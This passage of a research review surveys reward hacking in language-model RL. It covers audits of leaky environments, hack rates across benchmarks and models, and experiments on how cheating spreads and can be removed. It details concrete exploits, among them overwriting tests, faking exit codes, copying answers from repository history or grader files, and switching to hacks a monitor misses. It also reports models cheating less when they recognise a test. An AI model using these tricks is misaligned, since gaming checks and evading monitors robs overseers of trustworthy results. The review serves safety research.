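Xiaomi then removed later history, build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might reveal a solution. It also restricted network access and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. Before RL, it trained the model on rewritten versions of the model's own cheating episodes, in which the model recognises the mistake and goes back to the assigned task.

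Next, Xiaomi ran a "hack agent" on the cleaned environments. The agent tried known exploits and looked for new ones, and found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training. Engineers fixed those, ran the agent again and found more. Xiaomi measured the fraction of hackable environments after each round and stopped only when the agent couldn't find an exploit in any of them.

By that measure, the leaky share was zero when training started. The audit by Zarov and colleagues gives reason for caution because it found 519 leaking tasks in the public release, though Xiaomi may have trained on different tasks or packaged them differently for release. A search that finds no leaks also doesn't rule them out, since another attacker or more effort might find some.

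The share of tasks found to be hackable depends on the model attacking them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models attack 49 repository tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each patch that passed alongside the official fix and counted the task as hackable only if the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of the tasks. With the same prompt and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

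Both attackers saw part of the official fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. That rate is probably a better guide to what a model could find during RL, although a model in training also gets many more attempts than this attacker. A mix can become leakier in practice as the model improves, even if nobody changes an environment.

Rajan also found that audits can overestimate the leaky share if they count every passing patch as an exploit. When the attacker model couldn't see the official fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix. The model had been asked for a wrong patch that passed the tests, but it had repaired the bug instead.

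*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which three frontier models attacked 1,860 tasks from five command-line agent benchmarks. The models were told to cheat but couldn't see the graders' source code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. A task often had several different exploits, so fixing one would have left others available.

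These are benchmark tasks, and nobody has shown that training environments have the same rate of flaws. Models also often solve hackable tasks legitimately when nobody has told them to cheat. Rajan found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks (8%) from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but among 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Both numbers are lower bounds.

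### How many episodes contain a hack

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of episodes throughout the final run of both its models. In its batches of 25,088 episodes, a rate of 2% would mean about 500 hacks per training step, or about 15,000 over 30 steps. Xiaomi's online check for hacks covers only coding tasks, which make up 68% of the mix. If the 2% refers to coding episodes alone, the maximum is closer to 340 per step.

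To confirm a hack, a grading model looks at all 16 attempts at a task together. It can read the repository, the submitted patches, the test results and the record of each attempt, and run further tests. If it finds that a passing attempt depended on an outside or leaked answer, the trainer counts that attempt as a failure when calculating the advantages.

The grader checks only groups in which some attempts passed and others failed. It never checks a group in which all 16 attempts cheat successfully, but that group wouldn't have changed the model anyway. When the grader's output is unusable, the trainer keeps the original advantages, including those of any cheats. For some of the easier coding tasks, Xiaomi instead scores each attempt against criteria written in advance and multiplies the scores by the test result, so a cheat may lose only part of its reward.

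The online grader also sets a reward to zero only when a solution depends on an outside or leaked answer. Models that Xiaomi trained without this grader increasingly wrote code to get past the tests, for example by suppressing errors, loosening validation or changing settings specifically for the evaluation. The grader ranks such solutions lower, but they can still earn reward. Some would count as reward hacking under a broader definition, and the 2% figure may not include them.

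The 2% figure, like Anthropic's averages for Mythos Preview, doesn't show how widely the hacks were spread across prompts. Five hundred hacks could be one in each of 500 groups, which would affect almost a third of the prompts in a step, or eight in each of 63 groups, which would affect 4%.

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a judging model checks every submission that passes the tests and confirmed hacks get no reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding confirmed hacks from training altogether. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied solutions from old build folders and repository history in two of its training environments. All three papers describe the problem and the precautions, but none reports how often the models cheated.

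Two other developers at least say when the cheating appeared. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the usual leaks from repository tasks before training. Late in RL, the model began reconnecting the repositories to GitHub or downloading their history by other means. The Qwen team then blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a networking keyword. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. As the model became more capable, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache in one task and decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface in another.

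In both cases the exploit was available from the start, but the model only became able to use it later. A hack rate measured early in a run may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate at the end, and an environment with no apparent hacking at first may start rewarding it halfway through.

### Hacks that nobody catches

Confirmed hacks are the less worrying ones, at least where they earn no reward. The undetected hacks are the ones that training reinforces. Their number depends on what fraction of hacks the monitor catches:

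missed hacks = confirmed hacks × (1 − fraction caught) ÷ fraction caught.

If 2% of episodes in a batch of Xiaomi's size are confirmed hacks, and all of them really are hacks, the results would be as follows:

| Fraction of hacks caught | Missed hacks as a share of all episodes | Missed hacks per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 56 |
| 50% | 2% | 502 |
| 20% | 8% | 2,007 |

A low confirmed rate is reassuring only if the monitor is good. A fall in the rate could mean the model has switched to exploits the monitor doesn't detect. When the cheating in OpenSWE moved from the repository history to the network, a monitor that checked only for suspicious history commands would have shown a fall in cheating.

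Reading episodes by hand can also miss rare hacks. The Qwen team inspected episodes after introducing its block and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated hacking. But finding no cheating in 300 randomly chosen episodes rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. With a batch of 25,000 episodes, a 1% rate would still mean 250 hacks per step.

A better way to estimate how often wrong solutions earn reward is to recheck rewarded episodes more thoroughly. Rajan did this with public collections of successful coding episodes that developers had gathered as imitation data. In 873 episodes from one collection, SWE-smith, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix in a situation the task described. After a reviewing model discarded harmless and unclear differences, 6.9% were wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. The rate was 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3%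 for a newer collection from NVIDIA.

These are shares of rewarded episodes, so they aren't directly comparable with Xiaomi's 2%, which is a share of all episodes. If half of all episodes passed, a 6.9% share of the successes would be about 3.5% of the total. The shares also include many honest mistakes. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA collection were incomplete or broke something else, which doesn't suggest that the model was trying to fool the tests. Others were clearly cheating, including a SWE-smith patch that detected the random numbers the tests used and returned prepared answers from a table.

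Unlike Xiaomi's grader, Rajan's method can detect a bad patch that passes weak tests, but not a good patch that the model copied, because a copy of the official fix behaves correctly. Of the 3,973 SWE-smith patches that Rajan extracted, 280 were identical to the official fix. Many of those bugs may have had one obvious repair. But Zarov and colleagues found that in SWE-smith a single history command displayed the planted bug and another restored the original code, so some of the 280 could be copies. Finding out would require reading the episodes.

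Repairs can also fail unnoticed. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits in eight hackable tasks, and a judging model rated seven of the tasks as fixed. When Rajan ran the tests on both the exploits and the official fixes, only one repair worked. Most of the faulty tests rejected the official fix along with the exploit, so adding them would have made a leaky task impossible to pass honestly.

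## Cheating by released models on unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders can test a released model on their own tasks. Their scores aren't used to update the model's weights, so the test can't have taught the model to cheat, as a supposedly clean training environment might have. But developers seldom list their training environments, so the tasks may be more familiar to the model than they seem. For example, a new task to repair a code repository may closely resemble hundreds that the model has already practised on.

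### Tasks with no honest solution

For its system cards, Anthropic gives models coding problems that they can't solve legitimately and counts how often they hack. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with and without a prompt discouraging hacking. It also covers impossible tasks in which the model uses a computer's graphical interface.

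| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview's cheating rates on coding were lower than those of all previous Claude models. But it differed from Opus 4.6 most in how it responded to the warning. On coding, the warning cut Mythos Preview's rate by almost half and Opus 4.6's by a sixth. On computer use, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the warning than without it. Without the warning, the two models' coding rates differed by only 7.5 points. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each may be based on as few as 40 attempts, in which case the gap is three attempts. Training may have done more to teach Mythos Preview to obey instructions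 not to hack than to weaken its habit of hacking.

A model that hacks 37.5% of impossible problems will hack a much smaller share of ordinary ones, because most ordinary problems have an honest solution that passes. A better score might also reflect practice with this kind of test, since developers can train models on impossible problems like these.

### Tasks that a model could do honestly

Kunvar Thaman built the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* for the more common case in which honest work can succeed. The model gets a command line, Python, a folder of files and 15 minutes, with no network access. The four families of tasks are building data pipelines, tracing faults through logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records scattered over several files. A grader that the model can't access recomputes the right answer, and a check with fixed rules searches the record of the attempt for cheating,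 so an attempt can be both correct and a hack.

In one task, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the folder, found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers out in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

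Thaman ran 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025, on a standard and a harder version of each task. The harder version takes more tool calls to solve honestly (a median of 23 instead of 12), but it has the same exploits.

| Model | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 3.4% |
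| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be convincing on their own, but it is very unlikely that all 13 models would show an increase by chance. A cheating rate near zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no tendency to cheat, since it may have had no reason to cheat on them.

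Cheating also increased when Thaman joined tasks into chains, in which each task needs the output of the one before. It was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task in each family is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the model can no longer confirm its own work before submitting it. Thaman attributes the jump to this uncertainty about success, which would then matter more than the chain's length. The numbers are small, though, with only five chains per model at each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65.

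Thaman then hardened the environments by randomising intermediate results, checking every step, protecting the files used in scoring and hiding files the model didn't need. The hack rate, averaged over models and tasks, fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the models had mostly been cheating on tasks they could do without cheating. When o3 couldn't access the index file, it searched the log honestly. But hardening removes opportunities to cheat, so a model that behaves well in a hardened environment may still cheat in one with a loophole.

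### Siblings with different training

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's post-training centred on SFT, which R1-Zero skipped in favour of RL. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero cheated more in all four families, by 12 to 15 points. The overall gap is far too large to be sampling error, but the results for single families deserve little weight. Ten instances of a six-step family make about 60 scored steps, too few to measure a rate such as V3's 0.4% on data pipelines.

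Inventing accuracy figures for an untrained model is very different from giving the correctly formatted answers that R1-Zero's training rewarded. The behavior therefore looks more like a tendency that carried over to new tasks than an exploit repeated from training.

R1-Zero may have learned to cheat during RL, or examples that R1-Zero never saw may have taught V3 not to cheat. Testing their shared base model would help distinguish these possibilities. If it cheated about as rarely as V3, RL would have made R1-Zero cheat more. If it cheated as often as R1-Zero, V3's post-training would have suppressed an existing tendency. This test might be difficult because base models often follow instructions poorly.

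Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at the other three companies. OpenAI's rates range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, with o1, o3-mini and o4-mini in between. The models in each pair differ in many ways besides RL, including size and age. The Anthropic comparison is the weakest because it treats the older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%), as shaped more by RL than the later Sonnet 4.5 (0.0%). The difference could just as well show that Anthropic got better at preventing cheating.

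### What counts as cheating at chess

In 2025, Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board, and that o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the board is plainly cheating, but the violation in a newer chess test is less obvious.

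Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated another user's experiment on GPT-6 Astra. The prompt stated that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The environment included a chess engine, and the prompt did not forbid using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

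Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file defining them as what a model can work out with its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the file at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. A search through 41 wordings, with fresh runs of the most promising, found shorter fixes. Asking Astra to play with its "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a linked file reading "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games in ten.

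Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence of knowing misconduct. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools in front of it as part of its ability, and failing to infer an unstated rule is different from breaking a rule it understood. Brendan Long replies that this doesn't much help someone delegating real work, who needs the model to do what they intended the first time and can't keep rephrasing the request until it works.

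Hoang's objection matters for transfer because much agent training rewards using every available tool. If Astra carried that habit over to chess, the habit may have come from environments with no exploit in them, much as OpenAI's agents seem to have carried over what they learned from multi-agent tasks. But the longer definition comes close to banning the engine outright, so Astra's compliance with it doesn't show that its first reading was honest.

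The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said their actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Cheating after an explicit ban

An explicit rule removes most of the ambiguity about what counts as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The first prompt had no rule about cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the first prompt and 8.5% under the third. With no rule, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

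The remaining 8.5% is better evidence of a persistent habit than the 33.0%, because the third prompt makes the rule hard to miss. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so an increase of one or two cheats could be chance.

As the rules tightened, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Some models may have switched methods when the prompt banned the first one, which would suggest they had learned something broader than a single exploit. The ban may also have been least effective at deterring models already inclined to probe.

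Cheating rates vary a lot between tests of the same general kind. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five frontier models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each in UK AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The tasks, the opportunities to cheat and the definition of cheating all affect the rate, so comparing two models' rates tells us little unless both took the same test.

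### The December 2026 figures

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker made such a comparison for 20 models and led to news stories about how rarely the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The scenarios are private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

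| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

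Each figure averages results over the 25 scenarios, so, like the averages for whole training runs, it doesn't show how widely the cheating is spread. A score of 4% could come from one scenario in which the model always cheats or from occasional cheating in all of them. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, so researchers could check which pattern each model shows.

The ranking compares companies at one date, so it doesn't by itself show that cheating is declining. The fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests a decline within one company, and the older score is well above the newer model's interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI may have improved too, but the earlier evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which used different tasks from Gray Swan's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6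 Sol earlier in 2026, the model cheated so much that METR couldn't determine how capable it was. METR estimated that the longest tasks the model could handle were 11 hours by one calculation and far more than 16 by another.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites several reports of exploits growing longer and more complex. Models could be cheating less often but more elaborately.

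Low scores may also partly reflect models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of episodes. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can recognise Gray Swan's scenarios as tests without being told, its 4.1% score there understates how often it would cheat in unmonitored work.

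On a wider set of such environments, peralice found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, although both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Most of Fable's cheating came from two environments. Fable misstated the numbers its solution used in some episodes that first looked like grader errors. It also exploited a flawed speed test from Terminal-Bench 4.0 by doing much of the work outside the timed function. peralice calls these results tentative, but they suggest that Fable's improvement is greatest in environments that look like traps.

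### The incident assessments

Anthropic also looked for the training that led to four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively to justify an action). Neither is itself reward hacking, but biased reasoning is relevant because models often justify their cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of hacks by models with visible reasoning included an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical.

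Anthropic searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried the company most. Biased reasoning appeared in RL episodes but didn't become more common during training, which Anthropic takes to suggest that its environments don't directly reward it. That is a reasonable reading, but the behavior could have become more common in a few environments while the average stayed flat, or the model could have learned it in an earlier stage of training.

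The evidence about a remedy is stronger. When Anthropic added more alignment environments to RL, biased reasoning fell on an evaluation it had kept out of training. The behaviour has generally declined across Anthropic's production models, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 have the lowest rates. Anthropic hypothesises that the improvement comes from updated environments, both ordinary RL tasks and alignment tasks.

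The experiment supports part of that hypothesis by showing that training in some environments can change a model's conduct in others, here for the better. But it tested only the addition of good environments, so the effect of repairing bad ones remains unknown. The remedy's success also does not establish the cause, because alignment training could suppress biased reasoning wherever it came from. OpenAI's analysis of the Hugging Face incident links particular training episodes more closely to later behaviour, but without a controlled comparison.

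### Tracing the habit to its source

Models that cheat in log analysis, chess and cybersecurity, using whatever means each setting offers, are doing more than repeating one memorised trick. A general tendency to cheat is therefore plausible, but these results don't show where it began. By release, pretraining, SFT and every environment in the training mix have shaped the same weights. A model could get the same score on an unfamiliar test whether it learned to cheat from a hundred leaky coding tasks or from one badly designed office simulation.

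Cheating can move between tasks even without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Other agents copied cheats even when the cheats were labeled as rejected. A test of what a model learned in training therefore has to start each attempt from a fresh context, with no trace of other agents' cheating.

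Comparing sibling models narrows the search for the cause to the stage where their training diverged, and comparing successive checkpoints narrows it further. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, gives each the same unfamiliar tasks, and finds hack rates of 1%, 1%, 9% and 10%. Something in training between the second and third checkpoints raised the rate, so the developer can list the environments where cheating first earned reward during those 100 steps.

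OpenAI's o3 checkpoints help show when attention to the grader, a tendency related to cheating, grew during an RL run. But checkpoints only narrow down the possible causes. If six environments with exploitable flaws started rewarding cheats during the same 100 steps, the developer would have to repeat the training from a checkpoint from before those steps, with one environment fixed each time and possibly with several fixed together, since any one of the six might have been enough to cause the cheating.

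## Experiments that train on leaky environments and test elsewhere

Few people can repeat a frontier training run with one environment fixed, but researchers can train an open-weight model on environments with known exploits and test it on tasks it never trained on. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early example. After RL on a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheats, a model tampered with its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. Newer experiments have found much more cheating on unfamiliar tasks, but the amount varies a lot by task.

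### Where cheating carried over

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b on a large, varied set of coding environments that a model could cheat. They adapted some of the environments from existing collections and built the others. They never told the models about the exploits, either in the prompts or in earlier training, but both models found the first ones fairly easily.

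Yudelson and Ivanov wanted cheating to take some thought. In most earlier experiments, a single trick worked on every problem, so a model could memorise it. In their synthetic environment, the tests differed from task to task and shared only a command that had to finish with exit code zero, the signal for success. GPT-OSS still found a universal trick. It replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always returned zero. More often, though, it overwrote the tests or copied out the expected answers. Some cheats were tailored to the task. For example, a model asked for a compression algorithm could save the original data in a file, return a short string, and have the decompressor read the file. Kimi mostly wrote the expected answers straight into its code.

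After training, both models attempted hacks much more often than their untrained versions on tests outside the training mix, and they succeeded more often. These tests included ImpossibleBench, Palisade's chess game against Stockfish, and School of Reward Hacks, a collection of toy tasks, some of which don't involve programming. Another test measured whether a model would use more processors than it was allowed to speed up a calculation. Cheating on this test rose steadily over the run, even though the model never trained on it. In most cases, the model cheated by doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results while the timer was running, rather than by taking extra processors. Models had also learned to precompute answers during training.

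In other tests, the models missed exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious. In a maze test, a model could find the reward function in a file by looking around the file system. The models usually didn't look, but the few times one found the file, it exploited the function successfully. In a number-guessing game, both models took the highest-reward action when they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to find it. In many failed attempts, a model stopped after trying the first exploit it thought of, or it misjudged what the grader would reward.

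Hacking also increased on the non-coding part of School of Reward Hacks, so the models had learned to cheat at more than programming. They still cheated far less on other tasks than on software tasks.

### A toolkit of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of specific strategies, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, and a mild preference for trying them before honest work. They note that cheating rose sharply in tests that resembled the training environments or had obvious scoring rules, and much less in the rest. They argue that a general drive to get reward would have increased cheating fairly evenly wherever there was reward to gain.

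The argument is plausible, but the results from the maze and the guessing game could also be explained another way. In both, the models took the reward when they found a way to get it. A model with a strong drive for reward but little skill at searching would behave the same way. Training also included a slight length penalty, which Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge may have discouraged exploration. Putting the reward function in plain view would help separate the two explanations. If the models then exploited it every time, poor searching would explain the earlier failures better than a limited toolkit would.

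Yudelson and Ivanov list other reasons for caution. Almost all the training environments were software tasks, so the tricks may suit software best. Kimi was harder to train and never discovered hacks in one of the main environments. Near the end of the GPT-OSS run, the model began producing random tokens in a small fraction of episodes. They discarded that part of the run, but the fault may also have affected earlier checkpoints. They add that longer training or better settings might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

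Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, responding to Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, had suggested that a wider variety of exploits might lead models to learn something more general. Golechha, Black and Bloom responded to the same paper with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming contest problems. Every problem allowed the same three exploits. The model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests checked its answer, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

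In most runs where the prompt described the exploits, the model learned to cheat, even though the prompt also told it not to use them. In another set of runs, Golechha and colleagues left the hints out of the prompt and instead first trained the models on roughly 70,000 invented documents about the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat in RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat without any such prior training, so the training setup evidently matters a lot. Cheating became more consistent when Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%, as one would expect if RL reinforces cheating most where honest attempts fail.

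With only three exploits, each usable on every problem, a model can succeed by memorising them. A reader found signs of this in one of the published checkpoints. When the reader deleted the model's written reasoning and had it continue from there, it still cheated in all 20 attempts and carried out the hack correctly, though it could no longer solve the problem. A model that cheats this automatically has learned to use an exploit across many similar problems, but it may not have learned how to cheat on a different kind of task. Golechha and colleagues didn't test whether it had. Apart from the contest problems, their tests after RL measured broader misalignment, which rose in some runs and hardly at all in others.

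Yudelson and Ivanov's more varied environments come closer to testing the idea that variety produces a general tendency. Their models cheated on unfamiliar tasks, but less than they expected. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two projects also differed in models, tools and training methods. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a similar limit with supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits. The models mostly got more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted to look for them, though two models learned to replace real functionality with a mock version only after the fine-tuning.

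Warnings in the training prompt did little to prevent cheating in either project. Partway through a run, Yudelson and Ivanov added a notice calling reward hacking "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Reward and cheating both fell temporarily, and the models never mentioned the notice in the episodes the researchers read. After about 50 steps of training with the notice, cheating on ImpossibleBench was slightly higher than before. RL on leaky tasks can therefore train a model to ignore a ban, which may help explain why some released models cheat despite explicit rules.

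### Confining cheats to removable parameters

If a model's cheats are separate tricks, removing one should leave the others in place, but if they depend on the same machinery inside the model, removing that machinery should weaken them all. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that partly tests which is the case.

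GRAFT leaves the original model unchanged and adds two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete later. During RL, a monitor checks each attempt for cheating. If it flags an attempt, the update changes only the deletable set, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both sets. The monitor never alters the reward, so evading it earns no extra reward. In most experiments, the researchers also train the model with the deletable set switched off, often in a separate clean environment, so that it still works well after deletion.

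Cheats that the monitor misses update both sets, so the model might keep them. Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test. They first trained the model to imitate solutions that included some cheats, so it had a hack rate of 4.7% before RL. Their monitor detected only one exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. It missed two others: deleting the rule that each number must be used once, and swapping in an easier problem.

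When the researchers used this monitor to penalise cheating, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while it had both sets of new parameters. After the researchers deleted one set, its hack rate across all types fell to 1.6%. Deleting half the new parameters wasn't enough on its own, because a version trained by updating both sets on every attempt still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

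The undetected hacks hadn't emerged during GRAFT training, so the result doesn't show that the deleted parameters held general machinery for cheating. Ward and colleagues think the detected hack kept the others from developing. A model that already passes by replacing the test gains little from deleting a rule, so training would do little to reinforce that habit. This explanation doesn't require the two hacks to share any machinery.

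The experiments with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, are more informative about shared machinery. In one of six toy environments, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" when the question was about colour. The monitor missed "indeed", and when training penalised the other three words, the model used "indeed" consistently. In some of the toy environments, GRAFT models used undetected hacks throughout training, so crowding out can't explain why deletion removed those hacks.

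Ward and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen, though they consider their evidence for either limited. The deletable parameters may already have made an undetected hack likely, leaving less for the other set to learn. Or an update on an undetected hack may have mostly strengthened features already present in the deletable set. Both would require the detected and undetected hacks to have something in common inside the model. Some overlap would be unsurprising here, since saying "indeed" is almost the same trick as saying "actually". Inferring a similar overlap between, say, editing a test and searching a repository's history would be a much bigger step.

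GRAFT also worked with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on command-line coding episodes, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheats. They tested the model by explicitly asking it to cheat on 99 unfamiliar tasks. After the deletion it cheated on none of them, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% and a version trained without the routing on about 80%. Crowding out can't explain the result, because the training examples were fixed. But the researchers chose the labelled cheats at random, so those cheats probably resembled the unlabelled ones. There was also only one training run per method, so the result is weak evidence on whether different kinds of cheating rely on the same internal mechanisms.

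### A new exploit in a familiar format

Ward and colleagues also took models trained on Countdown-Code and tested them on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They adapted both to the same format, giving the model a solution file and an editable test file. The table shows the share of attempts that involved cheating, and its last two columns cover the main exploits on LeetCode.

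| Training | HumanEval, all hacks | LeetCode, all hacks | LeetCode, tests that always pass | LeetCode, hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.4% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 29.2% | 62.9% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Countdown-Code with penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| GRAFT before deletion | 8.7% | 39.6% | 3.2% | 30.8% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.2% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
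| Clean LeetCode only | 0.7% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 7.2% |

Cheating clearly carried over from the puzzle. RL on clean LeetCode problems didn't increase it, even on HumanEval, which suggests that RL on code isn't enough by itself to increase cheating. The effect of the penalty carried over too. Models penalised on the puzzle for using a test that always passes almost never used one on LeetCode, but they hard-coded answers nearly as often as the unpenalised models. The penalty seems to have discouraged that one method more than it taught the models to be honest in general.

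Hard-coding is the most interesting result because it wasn't possible as a cheat in Countdown-Code. Each puzzle has one set of numbers and no hidden tests, so a correct answer for those numbers is a complete solution. The models therefore used an exploit on LeetCode that had never earned them reward. The hard-coding may not have come from cheating, though. Solving a puzzle honestly also means answering a single case, and a model that carried this habit over to LeetCode would write code for the visible test and neglect the others. GRAFT offers some evidence against this explanation, because after the deletion the model still solved the puzzles honestly but hard-coded no more often than before RL. However, it had also practised on clean LeetCode problems, which may have corrected the habit.

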